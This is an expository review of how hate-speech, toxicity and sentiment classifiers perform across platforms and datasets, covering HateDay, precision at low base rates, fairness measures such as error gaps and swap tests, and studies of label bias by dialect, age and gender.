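The dataset also has few writers identified as women. Waseem and Hovy guessed gender from names and similar clues. They identified 50% of the writers as men and 2% as women, and could not classify the other 48%.

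### From Wikipedia to Twitter

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko studied what happens when a classifier is used on another platform. Their training data were about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, written between 2004 and 2015 and labelled toxic or normal. They used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and sorted its 20 topics by hand. Eleven were specific to Wikipedia, such as deleting articles or citing sources. These eleven covered 54% of the comments but only 18% of the toxic ones.

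Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko then trained BERT on the Wikipedia comments and tested it on tweets from two other datasets, including the sexist and racist tweets collected by Waseem and Hovy. They repeated the test after removing either all Wikipedia-specific comments or only the normal ones from the training data. The table shows the share of tweets the classifier labelled correctly.

| Tweets | All training comments | Without normal Wikipedia-specific comments | Without any Wikipedia-specific comments |
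|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 94% | 96% | 95% |
| Hateful | 62% | 67% | 65% |
| Sexist | 26% | 30% | 28% |
| Racist | 35% | 40% | 32% |
| Normal | 96% | 97% | 97% |

More than half of the training data was therefore almost useless for Twitter. It was not needed for Wikipedia either, since the F1 score there stayed at 0.89 without it. Adding more data of the same kind to triple the training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments, half toxic and half normal, did not change the average results.

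Platform-specific topics explain only a small part of the failure, because the classifier still missed 70% of the sexist tweets after the best of these changes. Differences between the datasets' definitions probably matter more. The Wikipedia annotators looked for comments that would drive someone out of a discussion, whereas Waseem and Hovy also counted negative stereotypes and unfounded criticism of a minority. Most of their sexist tweets come from two accounts, so 26% is a poor estimate of what share of sexist tweets the classifier would catch on Twitter as a whole.

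The problem doesn't show in the average F1 score of 0.90 over all these tweets, because the test contained 27,150 abusive tweets and only 3,430 sexist ones.

Garg and colleagues summarise another experiment, which applied boosted and topic-biased sampling to a single large dataset so that differences between platforms could not affect the comparison. In that experiment, the source of the texts mattered more than the sampling strategy.

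### Why precision falls when abuse is rare

A classifier can perform much worse in use than in testing even if it handles every kind of text equally well. Suppose it finds 80% of hateful texts (its recall) and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). In a dataset of 10,000 texts of which 30% are hateful, it flags 2,400 of the 3,000 hateful texts and 350 of the 7,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged texts that are hateful, is 2,400/2,750, or 87%.

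On a platform where 0.5% of texts are hateful, 10,000 texts include only 50 hateful ones. The classifier finds 40 of these and wrongly flags about 498 of the 9,950 harmless texts. Its precision is now 40/538, or 7%. In general,

precision = *rp* / [*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)],

where *r* is recall, *f* is the false-positive rate and *p* is the share of hateful texts.

The false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.4% for half of the flags on this platform to be right. On a test set in which 30% of texts are hateful, the same cut would raise precision only from 87% to 99%, so such a test set gives developers little reason to aim for it.

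### HateDay

*HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of the same name, designed to show how much hate speech an ordinary day on Twitter contains and how much of it classifiers find. The researchers started from all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from 21 September 2022, removed retweets, and drew twelve random samples of 20,000 tweets, 240,000 in total. Eight samples cover languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish), and four cover countries where most tweets are in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States).

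Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, following detailed prescriptive guidelines, and the majority vote decided the label. Hateful tweets attack people because of a group characteristic, while offensive tweets contain insults or swearing but no such attack. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, most of which were neutral.

On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful ones. The most common targets were political, racial and gender groups. In the German sample, up to 66% of the hate was political. Hate based on age was so rare that HateDay groups it with caste, disability and occupation in a residual category. The dataset is therefore of very little use for measuring how well classifiers detect hatred of older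 people.

Tonneau and colleagues tested Perspective API, publicly available hate-speech classifiers and two small language models. They used average precision, which summarises precision at every threshold and is 100% if all hateful texts rank above all non-hateful ones. Across models and samples, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck (short test cases written to probe known weaknesses), 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay.

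Part of this drop occurs because hateful texts are rare in HateDay. A classifier that ranks texts at random has an average precision about equal to the share of hateful texts, which would be 25% on a dataset where a quarter of the texts are hateful, but 0.7% on HateDay. A score of 9.4% on HateDay is therefore well above what guessing would achieve. Perspective API's scores also roughly follow the share of hateful tweets in the samples.

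| Sample | Hateful tweets | Average precision, academic datasets | Average precision, HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| German | 1.0% | 53.6% | 18.8% |
| United States | 0.5% | 58.9% | 12.3% |
| English | 0.4% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 44.1% | 8.6% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 31.6% | 9.1% |

The low score is still the relevant one for moderators, because they work with real tweets. But comparing 40% with 9.4% doesn't show how much unfamiliar kinds of text lower the classifiers' scores. Measuring that would require removing enough hateful texts from the academic datasets to make them as rare as they are in real tweets.

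Nigerian tweets provide better evidence that classifiers do worse on unfamiliar texts. A classifier built for Nigerian tweets had an average precision of 30.9%, while Perspective API had 8.6% on the same tweets. Because both were tested on the same tweets, the rarity of hateful tweets cannot explain the difference. Definitions of hate speech may explain some of it, since HateDay's guidelines partly reuse those used to build the Nigerian classifier.

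Tonneau and colleagues also compared the targets of hate in HateDay with those in academic datasets. Political hate was more common in HateDay for two thirds of the samples, and gender-based hate was often more common. Both were over-represented among the hateful tweets that classifiers missed, political hate in ten of the twelve samples and gender-based hate in seven. Detection was better where the targets in academic datasets matched the real ones more closely (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data had no significant correlation with performance. But with only twelve samples, India has a lot of influence on these correlations, and its high detection score may be due to its larger share of hate.

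The classifiers' mistakes also seem related to the labels. Many of the tweets that the classifiers scored highest were offensive but not hateful, or quoted hate speech to criticise it. Annotators had disagreed about an unusually large share of the hateful tweets that the classifiers missed.

HateDay is also skewed, since it covers one day on one platform. Its Kenyan sample contains only 31 hateful tweets, so the score for Kenya is very uncertain.

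### Ranking tweets for human review

In a follow-up, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had annotators label a larger sample from the same day, 540,000 tweets, and applied Twitter's own policy on hateful conduct. An average of 0.29% of tweets across the eight languages were hateful by this definition, less than half the HateDay figure. The difference shows how much the share of hateful tweets depends on the definition and the choice of samples.

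No threshold gave any of the classifiers both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a since-superseded language model, found a large share of the hateful tweets but had very low precision.

The classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. If 29 out of 10,000 tweets are hateful, a moderator who reads the top 320 will find about 14 of them, or one in every 22 tweets, compared with one in every 345 when reading at random. A classifier that is far too unreliable to delete tweets automatically can still save human reviewers a lot of work.

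The review workload remains large. In the original HateDay study, reviewing the top 1% of tweets caught only 20–40% of the hate in most samples. Reviewing the top 10% caught 70–90% in most samples but 40% in Turkish. For English, reviewing the top 10% would mean reading 5.1 million tweets a day.

### Newer models on unfamiliar datasets

Researchers more often test domain skew by training a classifier on one dataset and testing it on another. Yin and Zubiaga report that F1 scores most commonly drop by 20 to 40 points in such tests. In their own experiment, BERT scored between 0.63 and 0.75 on the dataset it had trained on, and between 0.47 and 0.63 on the other two. Most of these drops reflect both unfamiliar texts and different definitions of abuse.

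Changing the dataset can reduce a classifier's performance more than changing the language. In *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a multilingual version of BERT on English tweets and tested it on a second dataset in English, French and Arabic. They attributed the drop in performance on the English part to the change of dataset, and any further drop in French or Arabic to the change of language. The drop from changing the dataset was much larger.

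This calculation assumes that the change of dataset reduces performance equally in every language, which is doubtful here. Only 12% of the English test tweets counted as inoffensive, compared with 20% of the French and 27% of the Arabic ones, while about two thirds of the training tweets were inoffensive. The English test set therefore differed most from the training data, so the calculation may underestimate the effect of language in French and Arabic.

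*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) found that larger language models were better at detecting implicit hate in datasets they had not been trained on. *PersonaHate* (2026) trained classifiers on texts that a language model wrote from the viewpoints of invented people. The best classifiers had F1 scores above 70% on three of four outside datasets, even though these define hate speech differently. However, *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) reports limited progress on models that work across different kinds of hate speech. None of these scores is a good guide to precision on a real platform unless the test data contain as small a share of hate speech as the platform does.

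### Product reviews

Online shops and travel websites supply huge numbers of reviews, each with a star rating from the customer who wrote it. The rating sums up the whole purchase but does not record whether a dissatisfied customer was angry or sad, and a one-star review can be polite. Ratings can therefore train a sentiment classifier but not an emotion or toxicity classifier.

Reviews would be a poor source of toxic texts because reviewers mostly write about things, not people, and shops have good reason to remove insults. A toxicity dataset built from reviews would have even fewer toxic texts than a random sample of tweets, or would consist mainly of complaints about rude staff.

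Reviews come from customers who choose to write them, so people with strong opinions are probably over-represented. Different products also attract different customers. Hearing aid and video game reviews differ in vocabulary, and their writers are likely to differ in age. If a sentiment classifier trained on game reviews does badly on hearing aid reviews, the reason could be the product or the writers. Researchers can rarely tell which, because most review websites do not publish age or gender. Thelwall had to infer gender from first names on TripAdvisor. Trustpilot is an exception because some users gave their year of birth.

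Sentiment classifiers lose accuracy on product types they weren't trained on. In 2007, Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira tested this with Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Classifiers generally transferred better between similar types, such as electronics and kitchen appliances, than between dissimilar ones, such as books and kitchen appliances. One obvious reason is vocabulary. "Quiet" is praise for a dishwasher but a complaint about a loudspeaker, so a classifier trained only on dishwasher reviews will mistake the complaint for praise. Large language models should have less trouble with this because their pretraining text covers both products.

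A better vocabulary does not help a classifier recognize categories missing from its training labels. Some researchers discard middling ratings, as Fazzolari and colleagues did with their Booking reviews, which leaves only positive and negative examples. Social-media posts often express no opinion, but a classifier with only these two categories has to label "The museum opens at nine" as positive or negative.

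The share of negative texts also changes, with the same effect as in the hate-speech example. Suppose a sentiment classifier correctly labels 90% of positive reviews and 90% of negative ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 90% of the reviews it labels negative are negative. For a shop where only 10% of reviews are negative, this falls to 50%.

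## What fairness means here, and how labels affect it

The fifth premise is that classifiers turn skewed labels and texts into unequal errors. To test this, we must say which people we are comparing, because each comparison has its own measure. A classifier can misclassify what older people write, give a sentence a worse score because it contains the word "old", or match younger readers' opinions better than older readers'.

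### Three measures

The error gap compares groups of writers. If *y* is a text's gold label and *ŷ* is the classifier's label, the gap between groups A and B is

error gap = P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | writer in A) − P(*ŷ* ≠ *y* | writer in B).

A classifier that is wrong about 12% of one group's texts and 7% of another's has an error gap of five percentage points. Researchers often calculate separate gaps for false positives and for missed toxic texts, because two groups can have the same overall error rate but different kinds of error.

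The swap test concerns the people mentioned in a text. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, replace one group word with another and record how far the score moves. If *f*(*x*) is the score of text *x*, and *x*′ is a copy with the word swapped,

score change = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| over all swaps.

In one example, a toxicity classifier gives "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. Researchers have also found that words about gender and age change scores.

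The swap test needs no gold labels, but someone has to decide which swaps should leave the score unchanged. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a classifier that scores them differently may be right. Garg and colleagues expected fewer such exceptions among harmless comments, so they focused on those, but they still needed the annotators' labels to identify them.

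A third measure compares groups of readers. Let *m*ₐ(*x*) be the average rating that readers in group A give text *x*, *m*ᵦ(*x*) the same for group B, and *r* the correlation across texts:

agreement gap = *r*(*f*, *m*ₐ) − *r*(*f*, *m*ᵦ).

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to 300 texts from a hate-speech dataset, which volunteers from many countries rated online. Scores from Rewire, a commercial hate-speech detector, correlated at 0.60 with the ratings of native English speakers and 0.39 with those of non-native speakers. For Perspective API, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.32. Perspective passes this test even though its scores agree with neither group's ratings very well.

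Part of Rewire's gap is noise, because native speakers gave about 12 ratings per text, while the other raters gave 3.4 and agreed less among themselves. If we treat the agreement within each group as the reliability of a single rating, these two differences alone would lower a correlation of 0.60 to about 0.47.

### Passing one test and failing another

Suppose mostly young annotators labelled all four comments in a test set "not toxic". Younger readers agree, but older readers find the two comments about an "old lady" toxic.

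| Writer | Comment |
|---|---|
| Younger | "That gig was sick" |
| Younger | "The old lady at the till took forever" |
| Older | "A splendid concert" |
| Older | "The old lady next door never stops talking" |

One classifier flags the word "sick", another flags "old lady", and a third flags nothing.

| Classifier | Errors, younger writers | Errors, older writers | Does swapping "old" for "young" change the output? | Agreement with younger readers | Agreement with older readers |
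|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags "sick" | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | No | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Flags "old lady" | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | Yes | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Flags nothing | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | No | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The first classifier passes the swap test but has an error gap of 50 points. The second has no error gap but fails the swap test. The third passes the swap test and has no error gap, but when younger and older readers disagree, its output matches the younger readers' judgments.

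We could close the agreement gap by flagging only the comment about the till. The classifier would then agree with each group of readers on three of the four comments. But it would be wrong about one of the younger writers' comments and none of the older writers', so the error gap would return. When groups of readers disagree, a developer may have to choose between these two kinds of fairness.

### Outcome disparity and error disparity

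Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, distinguish two ways in which a classifier's results can be unfair. An error disparity is a difference in how wrong the classifier is about different groups, which is what the error gap measures. An outcome disparity exists when the classifier's labels for a group have a different distribution from the one they ought to have:

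Q(*Ŷ* | *A*) ≁ P(*Y* | *A*).

Here Q is the distribution of the classifier's labels for people with attribute *A*, such as a particular age or gender, P is the ideal distribution, and ≁ means "is not similar to".

Suppose a classifier is run on 100 posts by women and 100 by men, and 40 posts in each group are sad. It labels 40 posts in each group as sad, so there is no outcome disparity. All its labels for the women's posts are correct, but it misses 15 of the men's sad posts and labels 15 of their cheerful ones as sad, so its error rate is 0% for women and 30% for men. A company that only wants to count its sad customers would get the right number for both groups, but a helpline that uses the labels to decide whom to contact would contact 15 cheerful men and miss 15 sad ones.

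A classifier can also make the same number of errors in each group and still create a false difference between them. If it misses 10 sad posts by women and wrongly labels 10 cheerful posts by men as sad, the company would conclude that 30% of women's posts and 50% of men's are sad, although the true figure is 40% for both.

Shah and colleagues trace these disparities to four sources.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
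|---|---|---|
| Label bias | Annotators' labels differ from the ideal labels for a group | Annotators overlook sadness in men's posts |
| Selection bias | The training texts come from different people than the texts the classifier will judge | Most of the training posts are by young people |
| Overamplification | The model exaggerates a real difference | Women appear in 58% of a dataset's captions about people in kitchens, but in 63% of a model's captions |
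| Semantic bias | The model starts from word representations that contain stereotypes | "Doctor" is closer to "he" than to "she" |

Annotator bias causes label bias, and selection bias includes demographic gaps among writers and some kinds of domain skew. The other two kinds of bias can cause unequal results even if the annotators and writers are perfectly balanced, so an error gap alone is not evidence of bad labels.

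The framework requires an ideal distribution, which Shah and colleagues leave the researcher to define. That is reasonable for star ratings or for what a writer felt. But readers can legitimately disagree about what is offensive, so calling those labels biased assumes that some readers' judgments are the ideal ones.

### A biased yardstick

Because the training and test labels usually come from the same annotators, any mistakes those annotators made about one group are in both.

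Suppose again that there are 100 posts by women and 100 by men, with 40 sad posts in each group. Annotators recognise all 40 sad posts by women but only 20 of those by men, because the other 20 men grumble about work or make a joke instead of saying they feel low. A classifier trained on labels like these finds 36 of the women's sad posts. It finds 18 of the 20 men's posts that the annotators recognised and none of the 20 they missed. For simplicity, it never labels a cheerful post as sad.

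| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Posts by sad writers | 40 | 40 |
| Posts that annotators labelled sad | 40 | 20 |
| Posts that the classifier labelled sad | 36 | 18 |
| Recall according to the test set | 36/40 = 90% | 18/20 = 90% |
| True recall | 36/40 = 90% | 18/40 = 45% |

Measured against the test set's labels, the classifier has equal recall for women and men, although it actually misses 4 sad women and 22 sad men. Its overall error rate on those labels is even slightly lower for men, with 2 errors compared with 4 for women.

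Closer agreement with the gold labels would widen the true gap. A classifier that matched every gold label would find all 40 sad women and 20 of the 40 sad men, a gap of 50 points instead of 45. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves this more generally. If a classifier looks fair but the labels contain more errors for one group, its true unfairness is proportional to the difference in label errors, and increases as the classifier fits the faulty labels more accurately.

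A better classifier can also look less fair on this test. Suppose a new classifier detects 10 of the men's sad posts that the annotators missed. True recall for men rises from 45% to 70%, but the 10 new detections count as false positives. The measured false positives are now 10 of the 80 men's posts labelled not sad and none of the 60 women's. A developer who relied on this test might therefore reject the classifier as biased against men.

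In general,

true recall = *s* *r*₁ + (1 − *s*) *r*₂,

where *s* is the share of sad posts that the annotators recognised, *r*₁ is the classifier's recall on those posts, and *r*₂ is its recall on the posts the annotators missed. The test set only shows *r*₁. For the men in the example, true recall is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45. If the classifier found the overlooked posts as easily as the others, *r*₂ would equal *r*₁ and the test would give the right recall despite the bad labels. The problem is therefore greatest when the classifier has learned the annotators' blind spots.

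Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, examined the same problem in criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Researchers check its scores against new arrests because nobody has a record of every new crime. By this measure, COMPAS wrongly rates Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. A popular explanation is that this gap merely reflects a higher rearrest rate among Black defendants.

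Fogliato and colleagues assumed that both groups really reoffended equally often and that the police had failed to catch some of the white reoffenders. For the rates to be equal, there would have to be another 12 reoffenders among every 100 white defendants. The effect on the gaps depends on whether COMPAS had rated these people high-risk or low-risk, which the records cannot show. Under most assumptions, the true gaps were larger than the measured ones.

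To detect bias in the labels used to evaluate a classifier, researchers need labels from another source, such as the people who wrote the texts or annotators who know the group better. Such labels are scarce, so much of the evidence on real classifiers is less direct than the example.

### African American English

The best-known evidence that classifiers learn bias from their labels concerns African American English. The overview *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) still bases its case on two 2019 studies.

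In the first, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) used two Twitter datasets, the slur-heavy one from 2017 described earlier and a collection of about 100,000 tweets that Founta and colleagues released in 2018. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model by Blodgett and colleagues that had learned from 60 million tweets which words are typical of places with many Black or many white residents. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to have the gold label "offensive" in the first dataset (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the second (0.35).

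Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on held-out tweets.

| Result on held-out tweets | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset: wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2017 dataset: overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| 2018 dataset: wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2018 dataset: overall accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

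In the 2017 dataset, the classifier was more accurate on tweets in African American English, but it also wrongly flagged inoffensive ones as offensive five times as often. Both results were possible because annotators had labelled nearly all of the African American English tweets offensive. The classifier's error rate on these tweets was only 5.7% and its false-positive rate was 46.3%, so at most 12% of them can have lacked the offensive label. A fairness test based on accuracy alone would have found that the classifier favours African American English.

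The researchers also ran the classifiers on tweets from outside the two datasets. The classifier trained on the 2017 data gave tweets in African American English an average 39% probability of being offensive, compared with 19% for white-aligned tweets. For tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, the averages were closer, at 20% for African American writers and 13.5% for white writers. Nobody had labelled these tweets, so the gaps are outcome disparities. They indicate bias only if both groups' tweets are equally toxic on average, which Sap and colleagues assume but do not test.

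Their experiment with annotators gives more direct evidence about the labels. Separate groups of annotators rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the writer's likely race. For tweets in African American English, annotators answered "yes" to whether the tweet could offend anyone 42.5% of the time with the text alone, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the prompt about race.

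Annotators label the same words differently depending on what they know about the writer. This does not show which labels are right. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some annotators may have softened their answers to avoid appearing prejudiced, and 75% of the annotators were white. The researchers also did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the study does not show how much the extra information would reduce the gap in classifier errors.

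### Five datasets and one word

The second study, *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019), trained a simple word-based classifier on each of five Twitter datasets: the two that Sap's team used, the one by Waseem and Hovy, another that Waseem had feminist and anti-racism activists label, and a harassment dataset by Golbeck and colleagues. It then applied each classifier to tweets by people who mostly wrote in one of the two dialects, again using the model by Blodgett's team to tell the dialects apart.

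| Training data | Category | Black-aligned tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem's activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| 2017 dataset | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck and colleagues | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta and colleagues | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

Every classifier, including the one trained on the activists' labels, flagged black-aligned tweets more often than white-aligned tweets in these categories. The main exception in the other categories was racism, which the classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's data flagged in 0.1% of black-aligned and 0.3% of white-aligned tweets.

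A good part of the gap may come from one word, a variant of a racial slur that many African Americans use casually. It was 15 times as common in the black-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones, so Davidson and colleagues repeated the test using only tweets that contained it. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset classified 58% of the black-aligned tweets as hateful and 42% as offensive, compared with 65% and 35% of the white-aligned ones. In both groups, it put about 99% of the tweets in one of these two categories.

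The classifier therefore treats the word almost the same way whoever uses it, and the unequal result comes from how often each group uses it. That is still a reason to doubt the labels, because a word that is an insult from one speaker can be a greeting from another. However, a gap remained among tweets with a common sexist swearword, where the classifier trained on Founta's dataset classified 7.4% of the black-aligned tweets and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones as hateful.

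The study's significance tests add little to these ratios. Davidson and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of tweets and treated each sample as a separate observation, which makes even trivial differences statistically significant. A difference between 98.8% and 99.1%, for example, has a p-value below 0.001.

The main objection to both studies is that inferred dialect is a weak proxy for race. In the data with self-reported race, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at only 0.21 with the writer being African American. Many African Americans write most of their tweets in standard English, and other people use the dialect too. The findings therefore apply more to a way of writing than to Black writers in general, which is consistent with the smaller gap for self-reported race.

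Davidson and colleagues also acknowledge that the dialect model recognises black-aligned tweets by their vocabulary, some of which may be words that the datasets associate with abuse. If so, part of the gap would come from how the tweets were selected. Sap's team avoided this circularity by using self-reported race, so the 1.5-fold difference they found is probably the safer estimate for Black writers, though it still depends on the assumption of equal toxicity.

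Later work has found similar gaps. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six tools while controlling for grammar and meaning, and still found bias in most of them. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) reports that the widely used model toxic-bert scores African American English text as 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as Standard American English text.

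### Classifiers trained on one group's labels

The dialect studies start with biased results and infer that labels contributed. A more controlled approach is to train classifiers on the same texts, using labels from a different group of annotators for each classifier.

Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020), in *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, trained classifiers on labels from different demographic groups, using Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had checked for personal attacks. To compare men and women, they selected comments that at least six men and six women had labelled. They merged six men's labels into one set of gold labels, six women's into another, and three men's and three women's into a mixed set. They trained 20 classifiers for each type of set, drawing the annotators at random each time, and did the same for first language,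 age and education.

The table gives the average F1 scores. The p-values come from a comparison of the two groups' classifiers on the mixed test set.

| Test labels | Classifiers trained on first group | Classifiers trained on second group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men / women: men's labels | 0.850 | 0.846 | 0.83 |
| Men / women: women's labels | 0.855 | 0.859 | |
| Native / non-native English speakers: native labels | 0.814 | 0.768 | 0.001 |
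| Native / non-native English speakers: non-native labels | 0.818 | 0.786 | |
| Under 30 / over 30: younger labels | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.00000001 |
| Under 30 / over 30: older labels | 0.833 | 0.870 | |
| High school or less / more education: less educated labels | 0.885 | 0.839 | 0.0000001 |
| High school or less / more education: more educated labels | 0.861 | 0.830 | |

Annotators' first language, age and education made a significant difference, but gender did not. Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels predicted both native and non-native speakers' labels better than classifiers trained on non-native speakers' labels. Training on labels from less educated or older annotators gave the same advantage over training on labels from more educated or younger ones. If each group had its own view of what counts as an attack, we would instead expect classifiers to do best on labels from the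 group that trained them. The labels that produced better classifiers may have been easier to learn from, perhaps because those annotators were more consistent or marked more comments as attacks.

Age is the most likely source of a difference in viewpoint among annotators. The classifiers trained on older annotators' labels led by 0.037 when tested on older annotators' labels, but by only 0.005 when tested on younger annotators' labels.

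The very small p-values overstate how certain these results are. The 20 classifiers for each group learned from the same comments, with labels from overlapping sets of annotators, so they are not 20 independent experiments. Training 200 classifiers would have made the p-values even smaller without adding any annotators. Comparing the results with those from randomly formed groups would have shown how large a difference arises by chance.

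In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 annotators 20 pairs of comments each. The comments in a pair differed only in the group mentioned, such as Muslims in one and Christians in the other. Annotators said whether it would be unfair to delete one comment and keep the other, and so whether a moderator's decision should stay the same when the group changes.

Men and women gave similar answers. People who had only finished high school had 0.79 times the odds of accepting unequal treatment compared with people with a bachelor's degree, which means they more often wanted both comments treated alike. People aged 38 or over had 0.85 times the odds of younger people, but Lerner and colleagues describe the age result the other way round in their discussion, so its direction is uncertain. Annotators were also less willing to accept unequal treatment when the comments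 differed in the gender they mentioned than when they differed in the race they mentioned.

The researchers then trained classifiers on each group's labels. Because they lacked data, they used the annotators' guesses about what the average American would say, not the annotators' own opinions. On a common test set, balanced accuracy was 64.2% after training on white annotators' labels and 58.3% after training on non-white annotators' labels (chance is 50%). Again, training on a group's own labels gave no clear advantage in predicting that group's answers. Classifiers trained on white annotators' labels predicted non-white annotators' answers better than those trained on non-white annotators' labels (58.4% compared with 55.6%). Differences in the amount of training data may explain some of this.

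Both studies show that the choice of annotators affects a classifier, but neither shows that recruiting more annotators from a group makes the classifier work better for that group.

### The same classifier with different test labels

Changing who labels the test set can also change an existing classifier's measured performance. In *Impact of Annotator Demographics on Sentiment Dataset Labeling*, Ding, You and colleagues (2022) collected new sentiment ratings from 886 Americans for 500 short YouTube clips of people giving their opinions, with about 15 ratings per clip. They then tested three models trained on the dataset's original labels. The models used the speakers' words, voices and faces, so the results may not hold for text alone.

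Ding and colleagues divided the annotators into 16 groups by age and gender. A program searched for the mix of groups whose ratings were closest to the original labels and the mix whose ratings were furthest away. The table shows how often each model correctly told positive from negative sentiment.

| Test labels | MulT | MAG-BERT | MAG-XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original annotators | 79.1% | 81.1% | 86.1% |
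| New annotators, closest mix | 77.8% | 75.6% | 76.6% |
| New annotators, US population mix | 77.0% | 75.6% | 75.4% |
| New annotators, furthest mix | 72.9% | 71.5% | 72.9% |

MulT's accuracy differs by 4.9 points between the closest and furthest mixes, the best and worst cases the program could find. The study's headline figure of more than 4.5% comes from this gap. A mix that matches the US population differs from the closest one by only about one point.

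Some of the drop in the worst case is probably noise. Each clip had 15 ratings and there were 16 groups, so each group supplied on average less than one rating per clip. A mix that puts most of its weight on one or two small groups relies on very few people, and any classifier would match their average poorly. MulT matched women's ratings better than other people's (76.8% compared with 73.2%), but women also supplied 73% of the ratings, so their averages were more stable.

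The table also shows a larger effect that has little to do with demographics. MAG-XLNet's score drops by almost ten points when new people label the clips, even when their demographic mix is the one closest to the original annotators'. It beats MulT by seven points on the original labels but trails it by about one point on these new labels. MAG-XLNet had apparently learned habits of the original annotators that demographically similar annotators do not share.

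In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) asked three members of the group each post was about, and three outsiders, to judge whether the post would be toxic to that group. The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders more often saw harm where members did not, especially in posts about women, Jewish people and LGBTQ+ people, but for posts about Asian people, they more often missed harm that members saw.

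Each panel had only three people, and agreement within groups was modest, so chance must account for some of the 27.5%. But chance alone would not explain why the disagreements lean one way for some groups and the opposite way for Asian people. Suvarna and colleagues also tested existing toxicity detectors against the group members' labels and found an average accuracy of 63.6%. About 40% of the posts are toxic, so labeling every post harmless would be around 60% accurate.

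### How often researchers test fairness

Many researchers do not check for such differences. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a systematic review by Iftikhar and Ayyasamy of 56 hate-speech detection studies from 2017 to 2025. Only 20 of them (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, though studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones. The summary does not break the 20 studies down by type of test, so some may have compared errors between groups of writers while others only tested the effect of swapping words.

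## Gender differences in labelling and in classifier errors

Men and women mostly label texts alike, but emotion and sentiment classifiers make more mistakes on texts written by men. This gap is therefore more likely to come from differences in how men and women write about their feelings than from annotators of one gender outvoting the other.

### Men and women as annotators

*Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) compared men's and women's labels for comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Ten crowd workers had rated each comment on a five-step scale from very toxic to very healthy. Women's average toxicity scores were 0.043 lower than men's, a tiny difference. Women also agreed with each other slightly less than men did (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.468 compared with 0.494).

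The researchers then trained ten classifiers on men's labels, ten on women's and ten on a mixture. The table shows the share of toxic comments found by the classifiers trained only on men's labels and by those trained only on women's.

| Training labels | Tested on women's labels | Tested on men's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Women's | 43% | 47% |
| Men's | 42% | 46% |

Changing the gender of the annotators who labelled the training data made a difference of one point, while changing it for the test data made a difference of four. Binns and colleagues' figures show that classifiers trained on either gender's labels missed comments that women considered toxic more often than comments that men considered toxic. False-positive rates were similar for both genders' labels, although the paper says that the classifiers more often flagged comments that women considered harmless.

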